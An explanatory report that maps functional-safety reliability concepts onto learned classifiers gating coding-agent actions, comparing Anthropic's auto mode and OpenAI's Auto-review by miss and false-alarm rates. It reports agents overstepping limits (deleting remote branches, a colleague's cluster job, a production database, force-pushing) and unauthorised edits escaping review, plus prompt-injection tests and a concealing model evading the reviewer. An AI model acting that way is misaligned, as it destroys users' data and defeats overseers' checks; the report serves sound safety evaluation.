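# Reliability requirements for learned classifiers that permit or stop AI actions

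## Classifiers that permit or stop an AI's actions, and the basic terms of functional safety

A gating classifier is a learned model whose output determines whether another AI system's action goes ahead or that system halts. "Learned" means that the model's behaviour comes from training data rather than hand-written rules. Developers use gating classifiers to control coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run commands on a computer with little supervision. Similar arrangements exist in robots and aircraft. The classifier serves as what industrial engineers call a safety function, which brings a system to a safe state, or keeps it in one, when a particular hazard arises. Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with such functions, and most of its terms for how reliable they must be also apply to gating classifiers.

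One decision of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic's log of incidents involving its own agents. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (a branch is a separate line of work on a software project's files). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this case as an example of what a second model should catch. In auto mode, a setting of the coding agent Claude Code, the second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, and must output "allow" or "block" before the deletion runs. The correct output here is "block", because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible.

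According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), auto mode became the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026, but the classifier does not eliminate risk. An agent's mistakes can affect more than a few branches. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database (the live data of a running service) despite instructions forbidding it.

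### Permission gates and stop functions

A classifier used as a permission gate must approve an action before it runs. A stop function monitors a system that is already running and halts it on detecting danger. Process plants have long had both under other names. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses "interlock" for a device that prevents a control action which might start a hazard, and "trip" for one that detects the plant leaving its safe limits and returns it to a safe state. Unlike interlocks, trips should not reset themselves unless the designers can justify it.

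Auto mode has elements of both. When it blocks a single action, it gives the agent a reason, and the agent looks for another route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, it stops the model and calls in a human, or ends the program if there is no human to ask. A mistaken block at the gate leads to one retry, whereas halting the session each time would, in Anthropic's judgement, make auto mode hard to use for long tasks.

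Dangerous actions are easier to handle with a gate than with a stop function, because a gate decides before anything has happened and a refusal usually leaves things as they were. A stop function has to detect a problem already under way and act before the damage is done.

### Four outcomes, and why accuracy misleads

In functional safety, a demand is an occasion that requires the safety function to act. For a permission gate, a demand is a dangerous action, and for a stop function, it is a dangerous state. Harmless actions also pass through the classifier, but they are not demands. The counts below are invented and describe an agent that proposes 100,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous.

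| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous action (a demand) | Demand met: 80 | Miss: 20 | 100 |
| Harmless action | False alarm: 400 | Correct pass: 99,500 | 99,900 |
| Total | 480 | 99,520 | 100,000 |

Machine-learning researchers call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive. Safety engineers call them a dangerous failure and a spurious trip. The miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that get through, here 20 in 100, or 20 per cent. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the classifier blocks, here 400 in 99,900, or 0.4 per cent. Anthropic defines both rates the same way for its own classifier.

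Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, comes to 99.58 per cent. That sounds excellent until one compares it with a "classifier" that approves everything: this scores 99.9 per cent and misses every dangerous action. The reason is arithmetical. If *d* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

accuracy = 1 − *d* × *m* − (1 − *d*) × *f*.

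With *d* at 0.001, raising the miss rate from 0 to 100 per cent lowers accuracy by only a tenth of a percentage point. The false-alarm rate applies to the other 99.9 per cent of actions, so it affects accuracy far more. For the same reason, a large test can provide little information about misses. Only the 100 decisions in the top row of the table, out of 100,000, can be used to measure the miss rate.

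Rabanser and colleagues make a related criticism of the scores developers use to rank agents. An average success rate counts a formatting slip and a deleted file as one failure each. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining one per cent. The miss rate is a better measure than accuracy, but it partly shares this weakness, because twenty misses count the same whether they all involve stray branches or one involves a production database.

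### A conventional safety function

The usual teaching example in functional safety is a pressure vessel, a closed tank that can burst if the pressure inside climbs too high. *AI and Functional safety* (Myklebust, Lundteigen and Flehmig, 2024) presents a version in which sensors measure the pressure, a programmable controller compares it with a limit, and a shutdown valve responds to the controller's signal. Engineers call these parts the sensor, the logic unit and the final element. The logic can be a single rule that closes the valve if the pressure exceeds the limit. The safe state is the condition the function brings the system to, here a vessel cut off from its supply. Some safe states need continuous action to maintain. HSE gives the example of emergency cooling, where cutting the power would not be enough.

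The general international standard for such functions is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. A requirement under it has two parts: what the function must do, which comes from an analysis of the hazards, and how reliably it must do it, which comes from an assessment of the risk. IEC (2022) gives the example of a vessel with a valve that opens to relieve the pressure. The valve must open within two seconds when the pressure reaches 2.6 bar, and the function must make a rupture 150 times less likely.

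A permission gate has the same three parts. The record of messages and commands serves as the sensor, the classifier is the logic unit, and the software that withholds the command is the final element. All three have to work, so the classifier's miss rate is only part of the whole function's failure probability. HSE notes that in process plants the final element is often the least reliable part.

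A classifier's specification is less exact than a pressure limit. A gauge can show whether the pressure has reached 2.6 bar, but two careful people might disagree about whether "clean up old branches" authorised a deletion on a shared server, and no comparable measurement would settle it. The classifier can still perform a safety function. The guide *Functional safety and IEC 61508* (2004) defines a safety function by its task, which is to keep a risk at an accepted level, so a classifier with that task performs one whether or not its developers use the term. The guide also treats safety functions as one method among several, and puts designing out the hazard first.

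### Failure on demand and safety integrity levels

The probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety function fails when a demand arises. For the classifier in the table, it is 20 in 100, or 0.2, if the 100 dangerous actions resemble those it will meet in use and the rest of the gate works. The risk reduction factor is one divided by the PFD, so a factor of 150 corresponds to a PFD of about 0.0067. In an IEC example, a hazard would kill someone about once in ten years. A safety function with a factor of 80 reduces the frequency to once in 800 years but does not make the accident less deadly.

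PFD suits functions that act rarely, like the valve on a well-run vessel. Under IEC 61508, a function is in low-demand operation if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand operation if they come more often (Intertek, *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety*, 2026). A function that holds equipment in a safe state as part of its normal running is in continuous operation. For high-demand and continuous operation, the measure is dangerous failures per hour instead (Omron, *What Is The Difference Between Low Demand Mode Of Operation*). A classifier that checks a busy coding agent's actions will usually face dangerous ones more than once a year, which puts it in high-demand operation.

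The standard divides both measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* lists the bands in a table.

| Level | Low demand: PFD | Risk reduction factor | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
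| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The two scales match at one demand a year, although the hourly figures look much stricter than the PFDs. A function with a PFD of 0.1 and one demand a year fails dangerously about once in ten years, or 87,600 hours. That is roughly 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, the upper edge of SIL 1 on the hourly scale. When demands are more frequent, the allowed chance of failure on each one is lower.

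Suppose the agent in the earlier table took 1,000 hours over its 100,000 actions. It produced a demand every ten hours on average, and the classifier missed a dangerous action every fifty hours, or 0.02 per hour. The upper limit for SIL 1 is 2,000 times lower. To meet that limit at the same demand rate, the classifier could miss no more than one dangerous action in 10,000. Losing a branch is less serious than a vessel bursting, so a risk assessment might well find that less than SIL 1 is enough. The calculation gives only a rough idea of how far a respectable machine learning test result is from the lowest grade on the industrial scale.

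### Random and systematic failure

A classifier that missed fewer than one in 10,000 would still not have earned a SIL, because SILs also address systematic failures. Random failures come from hardware wearing out, as when a valve corrodes or a sensor drifts. Systematic failures are errors in the design, the data or the specification, and they recur whenever the same conditions recur. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on random failures, but systematic failures needed much more attention as control systems grew more complex. IEC gives this as the reason for having SILs. It cites an HSE study of 34 incidents involving control systems, in which errors in the specification were the primary cause of 44 per cent of the incidents. Design, implementation, installation and commissioning accounted for another 21 per cent, so most of the primary causes were present before the systems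 entered service.

Random and systematic failures also need different remedies. Engineers guard against random failures by installing redundant parts, such as three sensors of which two must agree, and by running periodic proof tests to find unnoticed faults, such as a stuck valve. These measures do little against design errors, since a duplicate contains the same error. For systematic failures, HSE prescribes disciplined development, from the hazard analysis through to later modifications, and diversity, meaning protective systems that differ in technology, manufacturer or software.

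A learned classifier's misses are almost all systematic, because its parameters do not degrade over time. If training left it unable to recognise some kind of dangerous command, it will remain unable for as long as it is in use, and an industrial proof test would find no change. Some models give varying answers to the same input, a difficulty that Myklebust and colleagues list, but this variation also comes from how developers built and run the model.

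A probability of failure is still meaningful for such a classifier, because nobody knows which situations will come up next. The PFD describes how often the classifier meets situations in its blind spots, which depends on its operating profile, the mix and frequency of situations it meets in real use. The PFD can therefore change when a different group of people uses the classifier, even if the model stays the same.

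This is why each SIL includes, besides the figure in the table, requirements for how developers specify, design, check and modify the system. IEC 61508 makes these requirements more rigorous at each higher level. It also grades how well a component's development guarded against systematic failures, and calls this grade systematic capability. The current edition dates from 2010. According to IEC (2026), voting on the first part of a third edition closed on 13 November 2026, and the new edition distinguishes more clearly between the SIL that a function requires and the systematic capability that has been achieved. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date.

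So a classifier that let through one dangerous action in 500 during testing would have a failure figure within the SIL 2 band for low demand, but that figure alone would not qualify it for a SIL. Testers tend to base their cases on the same understanding of the hazard as the specification, so both omit any danger that nobody thought of. Following the prescribed steps is not enough either, because a team can follow every one and still not know how often its product fails.

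### What "certified" means

A certified component is one that an independent assessor has examined against a named standard and found to meet its stated requirements. The foreword to the draft third edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025) states that IEC does not certify anything; independent certification bodies do that work. Intertek's *Functional Safety (FS) Certification* lists the stages of certification as application, evaluation, review and a final decision. In *Functional safety assessment*, the Swedish research institute RISE offers a full report and a certificate of one or two pages describing the safety requirements that the product meets.

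Omron's *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required* explains that a company may be able to use its own assessors instead of getting an outside certificate, if they are sufficiently skilled and separate enough from the development team. A SIL applies to a complete safety function, and HSE cautions that a supplier's quoted SIL for a subsystem does not remove the need to confirm that the whole function reaches its level. For example, a certified controller cannot provide protection if it is wired to an unsuitable valve.

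Learned classifiers are normally non-certified components, meaning that no accepted assessment exists against the safety standard that applies to their use. Anthropic's two accounts of auto mode report test results and attacks by outside testers, which are useful evidence, but they report no such assessment. An assessment would also be difficult to carry out. Myklebust and colleagues point out that the specification enters a trained model only indirectly, through the data, and that it is hard to explain afterwards why the model gives the output it does. When they wrote, existing functional safety standards did not cover preparing the data, training the model or monitoring its inputs for drift. The draft third edition of IEC 61508, which BSI, the British standards body, has released for comment, includes some AI techniques, subject to conditions.

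Anyone who relies on a non-certified classifier has to answer the questions that an assessment would have covered. They need to determine the highest acceptable miss rate, given the possible harm and the number of demands the classifier will face, and how much testing would show that the classifier meets it. They also need to determine how long those answers remain valid once the classifier, the agent or their work changes.

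## How permission classifiers for coding agents work and how often they miss

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are coding agents that can have a model, instead of a person, decide whether to approve their riskier actions. Anthropic calls this feature auto mode, and OpenAI calls its version Auto-review. Both companies have published error rates for these features. Published miss rates for auto mode alone range from about 6 to 81 per cent, depending on which dangerous actions the testers chose, how they decided that an action was dangerous and how much of the system they tested.

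### One action's route through auto mode

Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent may be overeager to finish the task and go further than the user would approve. It may misjudge how much an action will affect. It may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection). Or it may pursue a goal of its own, though Anthropic wrote in March 2026 that it did not see this in practice. The developers tuned the classifier for the first two, because internal testing had produced examples of both.

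In one incident from the company's log, a user on a shared computing cluster told the agent to "cancel my job". The agent listed the cluster's jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it.

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks such a command against a fixed list of tools that cannot change anything, like those for reading and searching files, and against any rules the user has set to allow particular commands. Anything that matches runs at once. Some users have allowed every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system), but auto mode suspends rules that broad because they would let the most destructive commands bypass the classifier. The command to delete the job matches neither the list nor the rules.

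Claude Code then checks whether the action is a file edit inside the project folder. These edits run without review because checking each one would slow down ordinary coding, and because developers can usually inspect and undo them with version control, software that records every change to a project's files. Deleting a job on a cluster is not a file edit, so the command goes to the classifier. Most other shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project also go to the classifier.

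The classifier is a general-purpose language model (Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026) with a long written prompt. In the first stage, it produces a single token, the smallest unit of text it handles, meaning either "block" or "allow". It is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is "allow", as it is for most commands, the command runs without further checks. If the answer is "block", the model receives the same material again with a different final instruction, to reason in writing before deciding. Only this second answer can stop the action. The second stage takes less computation than a fresh check because the system has already processed nearly all of the input.

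Most of the prompt is the same for every user. It explains how to work out what a command will do, even if it looks like something else, and what the user has authorised. Users can change which places count as trusted, which kinds of action are blocked and which exceptions apply. The default version in March had more than twenty blocking rules, which covered destroying or leaking data, weakening security, relying on untrusted sources, and bypassing review or interfering with other people's work. The model is supposed to check the blocking rules, then the exceptions, then the user's intent. For example, "Cancel my job" authorises the deletion of one job without identifying it, and the closest match by name could be a colleague's, so the model should block the deletion.

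An agent can also hand part of its task to a second agent. The classifier checks the assignment before the second agent starts, because afterwards the first agent's instruction would look like a user's request. The classifier reviews the second agent's actions again when that agent returns its work.

### What the classifier receives

Claude Code gives the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could write a persuasive justification for a bad action, for example that the user had implicitly approved it earlier. It removes the results of commands because they are the main route by which an attacker's text enters a session.

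Anthropic also tested the classifier with more input and with less input than the chosen design uses. Adding the agent's messages and the command results made it do worse on a test set of overeager actions. Given only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

In the cluster example, the classifier receives the command to delete a particular job but not the list of jobs that the agent consulted. It cannot tell whether the agent took the job's name from that list or made it up, and it has no direct way to check whose job it is. Anthropic accepted this limitation because withholding such results makes the classifier more resistant to prompt injection. A separate detector scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take control of the agent.

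Anthropic has since changed some of these details. According to its documentation, the default classifier model in November 2026 was Claude Sonnet 5. The classifier also received the project's file of standing instructions and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, a report on whether any such work existed. Edits inside the project folder still skipped the classifier, except those to protected files and folders, such as the ones that hold the agent's own settings.

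The documentation also describes a weakness of relying on a transcript. If a user writes "don't push" (do not upload changes to the shared copy), the classifier treats this as a reason to block uploads. But it looks for the message again at each check, and Claude Code shortens long sessions to fit the model's limits. If the shortening removes the message, the classifier no longer applies the restriction. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a guarantee to write a fixed rule instead.

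### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex normally runs inside a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system enforces on a program. By default, the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run commands on the local machine, but it has no network access. When it needs to do more, it asks for permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI had a separate agent, instead of the user, decide on these requests. In April 2026 that agent ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking. According to the paper, it is separate because the main agent's training rewards finishing the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a refusal as another obstacle.

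OpenAI's reviewing agent receives more information than Anthropic's classifier does. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, it receives the user's messages, the main agent's visible updates, its relevant commands and their results, and the action that needs approval. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also run its own read-only checks, though it rarely does. In the cluster example, such a reviewer could compare the job's name with the list the agent had retrieved, but it would also be exposed to any hostile text in that list, which Anthropic's design avoids.

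Most actions never reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to review. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 actions.

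Both products therefore exempt a large class of actions from review. Codex limits what those actions can reach, while Claude Code's exemption relies on someone being able to notice and reverse a bad edit. Neither approach prevents all harm, since an agent confined to a project folder can still ruin the files in it.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March 2026, Anthropic published its first error rates for auto mode, from tests it ran itself on three sets of actions. The first set contained 10,000 real commands and other actions from its employees' sessions. The second contained 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The third contained 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the organisation, many of them disguised.

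| | False alarms, real use (10,000) | Misses, real overeager actions (52) | Misses, artificial data leaks (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The pattern follows from the design. The second stage re-examines only what the first has flagged, so it can turn a block into an approval but never an approval into a block. Adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. If *m*₁ is the first stage's miss rate and *r* is the share of correctly flagged actions that the second stage releases, the miss rate for both stages together is

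*m* = *m*₁ + (1 − *m*₁) × *r*.

For overeager actions, *r* comes to about 11 per cent, and for data leaks about 4 per cent. The second stage released about 95 per cent of the harmless actions that the first had flagged.

Anthropic accepted the extra misses because the first stage alone would have blocked too many harmless actions. Suppose the classifier checks 100 harmless actions in a session and its errors are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 8.5 per cent, it would almost certainly block at least one of them. At 0.4 per cent, the chance is about one in three. Users can tolerate that because a blocked agent usually only has to try again.

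The number of additional dangerous actions the second stage lets through depends on how often the agent attempts them, which Anthropic did not report. At the hypothetical rate used earlier, one dangerous action in 1,000, the second stage would prevent about 810 false alarms in 10,000 actions and let through about one more dangerous action. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm the action would do.

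The 17 per cent miss rate deserves the most attention because it comes from actions the agent really attempted, but it also has the weakest statistical basis. It reflects about nine misses in 52 cases, so each case moves the rate by about two percentage points. The set is small because it includes only dangerous actions that an agent attempted in a real session and that someone noticed. The classifier may do better or worse on overeager actions that nobody noticed.

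### Mistaking a remark for consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger, and its written reasoning mentioned the deletion or the change to shared infrastructure. It then misjudged whether the user had agreed to that action.

In one example, the user said "clean up the PR" and the agent tried to force-push. A PR, or pull request, is a proposed set of changes that colleagues review before it joins the main project. A force-push replaces the history stored on the shared server and can erase other people's work. Tidying a pull request sometimes involves a force-push, but the user had not mentioned one. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one. Anthropic tried to correct the problem by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

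This failure will recur whenever a user makes a loosely worded request, which is common, and the agent chooses a drastic way to carry it out. Training the classifier to recognise more kinds of dangerous command would do little to prevent this, because it had already recognised the command in these cases.

Anthropic's current rules are more explicit about consent. Some block an action whatever the user has said, and by default these cover sending data to outsiders. Others allow the action if the user has directly and specifically described it. For example, a user can authorise a force-push by saying "force-push this branch". "Clean up the repo" (the repository, where a project's files are stored) is not enough, and neither is a general remark such as "you can force-push", because it does not name the branch.

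The unconditional rules should prevent this type of miss for the actions they cover, since consent no longer affects the decision, but the classifier still has to recognise that a rule applies. For other actions, a clearer standard helps only if the model follows it. The March prompt already stated that a request to clean up branches did not authorise deleting a batch of them, and the classifier still made this kind of error.

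### OpenAI's figures for Auto-review

Trębacz and colleagues report OpenAI's own tests, which measured recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer denies. On artificial cases of overeagerness, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations, recall was 90.3 per cent, so the reviewer missed 9.7 per cent. On artificial prompt injections, recall was 99.3 per cent and the miss rate was 0.7 per cent.

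The injection figure covers three kinds of attack: running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2 per cent, raising the miss rate from under 1 per cent to nearly 10. They say the reviewer allowed most of the additional cases because the harm was not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, many of these misses reflect disagreement about how serious harm must be before the reviewer should stop an action.

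On a third test, MonitoringBench [Hard], recall was 96.1 per cent. Here OpenAI counted a success if the reviewer would have rejected at least one action in a sequence. This is easier than stopping each dangerous action, because the reviewer has several chances and a rejection counts even if it comes after some of the damage. OpenAI built or borrowed all three test sets, rather than drawing them from ordinary use, because its internal traffic contained too few dangerous actions.

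The company also reports that, in a sample of employees' sessions, Auto-review approved 99.1 per cent of the requests that users had approved. If the users were right to approve all of them, this implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.9 per cent. The figure does not measure how often Auto-review approves requests it should stop.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that human and automated attackers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and OpenAI was still working on these when it published. They also warn that Auto-review does not protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where actions are not reviewed.

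### People and the classifier on the same commands

A miss rate of 17 per cent has to be compared with what would happen without the classifier. Users approve nearly all the requests that Claude Code shows them. Anthropic put the share at 93 per cent in March 2026 and 97 per cent in August. Most requests are harmless, so high approval does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they can refuse when they engage with what they are reading.

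To measure how many dangerous commands people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study, knowing that they were being evaluated but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The research company recorded whether the tester approved it, but the command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode.

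The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6 per cent), and auto mode stopped 937 (89 per cent). Anthropic also reported how often one caught a command that the other allowed, and the rest of the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocks | Classifier allows | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocks | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approves | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

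The classifier's miss rate was 11 per cent (bottom row). The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that it missed (middle column), so if people as inattentive as these had reviewed the commands it allowed, they would have caught very few of its misses.

People also became less attentive as a session went on. Early in a session they stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands, but after 50 or more requests they stopped only about 5 per cent. The classifier's rate did not change with session length. The decline in people's attention is the strongest evidence for replacing routine human approval, because it appeared within the experiment and matches how people respond to repetitive warnings.

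The size of the gap is less certain to carry over to other settings. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed files. A developer might be more careful with a command aimed at the company's live database. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, and they were unrelated to the agent's earlier work. That probably made them easier for the classifier to catch, since the session would contain few remarks it could mistake for consent. Anthropic reported no false-alarm rate for these sessions, so readers can't weigh the dangerous commands the classifier caught against the safe ones it stopped.

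Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a production database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

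These figures are consistent with the experiment, but they are weaker evidence about the classifier. Users chose their own mode, and some may keep manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look worse. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flag auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the share with serious harm would fall even if no harm had been prevented. Neither percentage is a miss rate, because nobody counted the dangerous actions that the classifier or the users stopped.

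### The injection test

Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test its own and OpenAI's products with prompt injection attacks in July 2026. The testers prepared 72 scenarios, which they kept from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as data theft or financial fraud. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review, 42 attempts (5.83 per cent) succeeded.

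The result for Claude is impressive for the product as a whole but is weak evidence about the classifier, because the classifier and the detector that scans command results had almost nothing left to stop. With every safeguard of this kind switched off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average, or about twice in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

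In the same test, 137 of the attacks (19.03 per cent) succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol when it had full access and no reviewer. Auto-review mode, including its sandbox, therefore prevented about seven in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded. The comparison between the two companies needs some care because the testers had developed their attacks against an older Claude model, they left out the protections in both firms' own browser extensions, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

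Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people for approval. But he points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the August experiment still got through, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection result. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

### A stress test with ambiguous requests

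The highest miss rates come from *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), the only study here that neither company ran or commissioned. Its main text names no outside funder. Researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich tested auto mode in April 2026 to see how the gate performs when a user's general aim is clear but its exact limits are not.

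The evaluation used 128 purpose-written requests for four kinds of maintenance work: deleting old branches, cancelling jobs on a cluster, restarting faulty services and removing stored files. The wording ranged from an exact instruction that named one job to a vague remark that a job "could use attention". Some requests concerned a single item and others a range of items. Half involved a low-risk setting and half a high-risk one, such as a queue of production jobs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried out the work in isolated environments with simulated tools.

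A fixed rule determined which items each request covered, based on ticket number, owner and setting. The environments also contained similar items that the agent had to leave alone, including jobs whose names differed from the authorised ones by one letter. Another Claude model compared each action with the rule. A person checked 50 of its decisions and agreed with 44, and the researchers calculated that reversing the six disputed ones would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points.

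The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised.

| | Unauthorised actions | Missed | Authorised actions | Blocked by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Went to the classifier (160) | 91 | 64 (70.3%) | 69 | 22 (31.9%) |
| Exempt file edits (93) | 51 | 51 (100%) | 42 | 0 |
| All actions (253) | 142 | 115 (81.0%) | 111 | 22 (19.8%) |

The exempt edits made up 36.8 per cent of all actions. They occurred because the simulated environments kept their records in files inside the project folder. When the agent could not find the usual tool for removing a stored file, it edited the record instead, which auto mode allows. The agent was using whatever means were available, not trying to avoid the classifier.

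How often this happens elsewhere depends on what a project folder contains. In an ordinary software project, most edits change source code and take effect only after someone has reviewed and released it. But some teams keep the settings of their live systems in project files, where an edit can do as much as a command. The 36.8 per cent figure reflects the simulated environments and is not an estimate for typical users. The gap in coverage itself is part of auto mode's design.

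The classifier also performed poorly on the actions it did receive, missing 70.3 per cent of the unauthorised ones and blocking nearly a third of the authorised ones. It blocked actions more readily in high-risk settings than in low-risk ones, but was not much better at telling the two kinds of action apart. The overall miss rate was 74.7 per cent in high-risk settings, against 88.1 per cent in low-risk ones, while the false-alarm rate was 34.8 per cent, against 9.2 per cent.

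As a possible explanation, Ji and colleagues report that the classifier was more likely to block broad commands that affected many items than precise commands aimed at one wrong item, although they warn that differences between the four kinds of work explain part of this pattern. The classifier can detect breadth from the command itself, but the command often does not show whether a particular job belongs to the user, and the classifier does not receive the results that would reveal it.

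The researchers also ran the same requests without a gate. The agent completed 29.7 per cent of the tasks safely without the gate and 32.8 per cent with it, so auto mode made little difference here.

### How 11, 17 and 81 per cent can all be right

Each of these percentages answers a different question, and Ji and colleagues themselves warn against comparing their rates directly with Anthropic's 17 per cent.

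| Miss rate | Dangerous actions tested | Who or what decided they were dangerous | Part of the system covered | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | Obvious commands placed in permission requests | The study's designers | Decisions on those commands | Anthropic, through a research company |
| 17% | 52 overeager actions from real sessions | Employees who refused them, or later flags | The two-stage classifier | Anthropic |
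| 81% | Unauthorised actions after ambiguous requests | A fixed rule about ticket, owner and setting | Classifier and exempt edits | University researchers |

The cases a classifier judges differ most in the actions themselves. A destructive command unrelated to the task is easier to catch than one that follows naturally from a vague request. A command that targets the wrong one of two jobs with nearly identical names is harder still to catch. A classifier can have a different miss rate for each kind of action, and its overall miss rate in use is the average of these rates, weighted by how often each kind occurs.

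Suppose a classifier misses 11 per cent of obvious dangers and 70 per cent of ambiguous ones. If 90 per cent of the dangers a user's agents produce are obvious, it misses about 17 per cent overall. If half are ambiguous, it misses about 41 per cent. The overall miss rate depends on the operating profile, meaning the mix of dangers the classifier faces, so a team cannot use any of the published figures as its probability of failure on demand until it knows what mix its own agents produce.

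The measured miss rate also depends on how actions are labeled. An employee who watches an agent cancel six jobs may not notice that one belonged to someone else, so the action never enters a collection of overeager actions. A fixed rule would always count it. OpenAI's injection figures show the same effect within one company's tests. A strict rule gives consistent labels, but it can also label as dangerous some actions that the user would not have minded.

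The boundary of the tested system accounts for the difference between 70 and 81 per cent. If *u* is the share of dangerous actions that never reach the classifier and *m* is its miss rate on the rest, then

overall miss rate = *u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*.

In the stress test *u* was 51 out of 142, or 36 per cent, so even a perfect classifier would have left the overall miss rate at 36 per cent. If only a tenth of the dangerous actions took an exempt route, a classifier that missed 17 per cent of the others would leave an overall miss rate of 25 per cent, which is the rate that matters to users who lose files.

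The software also changed between the tests. The March and April tests were close enough in time that they covered much the same system. By August, Anthropic had strengthened the classifier against attacks that outside testers had found, and it later changed the default model to Sonnet 5. The lower August figure may partly reflect a better classifier, but the commands in that experiment differed too much from the earlier ones to tell how much.

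### "Better than the average user" as a standard

Anthropic's stated test for making auto mode the default was whether it is at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts". Auto mode passes comfortably on the August evidence, because even if real developers are several times more attentive than the paid testers, they would still miss obvious dangers more often than the classifier does.

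For many users, the realistic alternative to a classifier is running the agent with few or no permission checks. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. In July 2026 OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux said that this happened most often in sessions with full access, where neither the sandbox nor Auto-review was active. Auto-review might still have missed some of the deletions.

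As a safety requirement, however, the standard has a serious flaw because it is only as strict as the people in the comparison are reliable. The testers in the experiment had a miss rate of 86.4 per cent, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 1.2. A safety engineer would give such a check almost no credit. The classifier did much better, with a factor of about 9, but that is still just short of the 10 at which SIL 1 begins on the low-demand scale. A SIL 1 rating would also depend on how often demands arise and how the model was developed.

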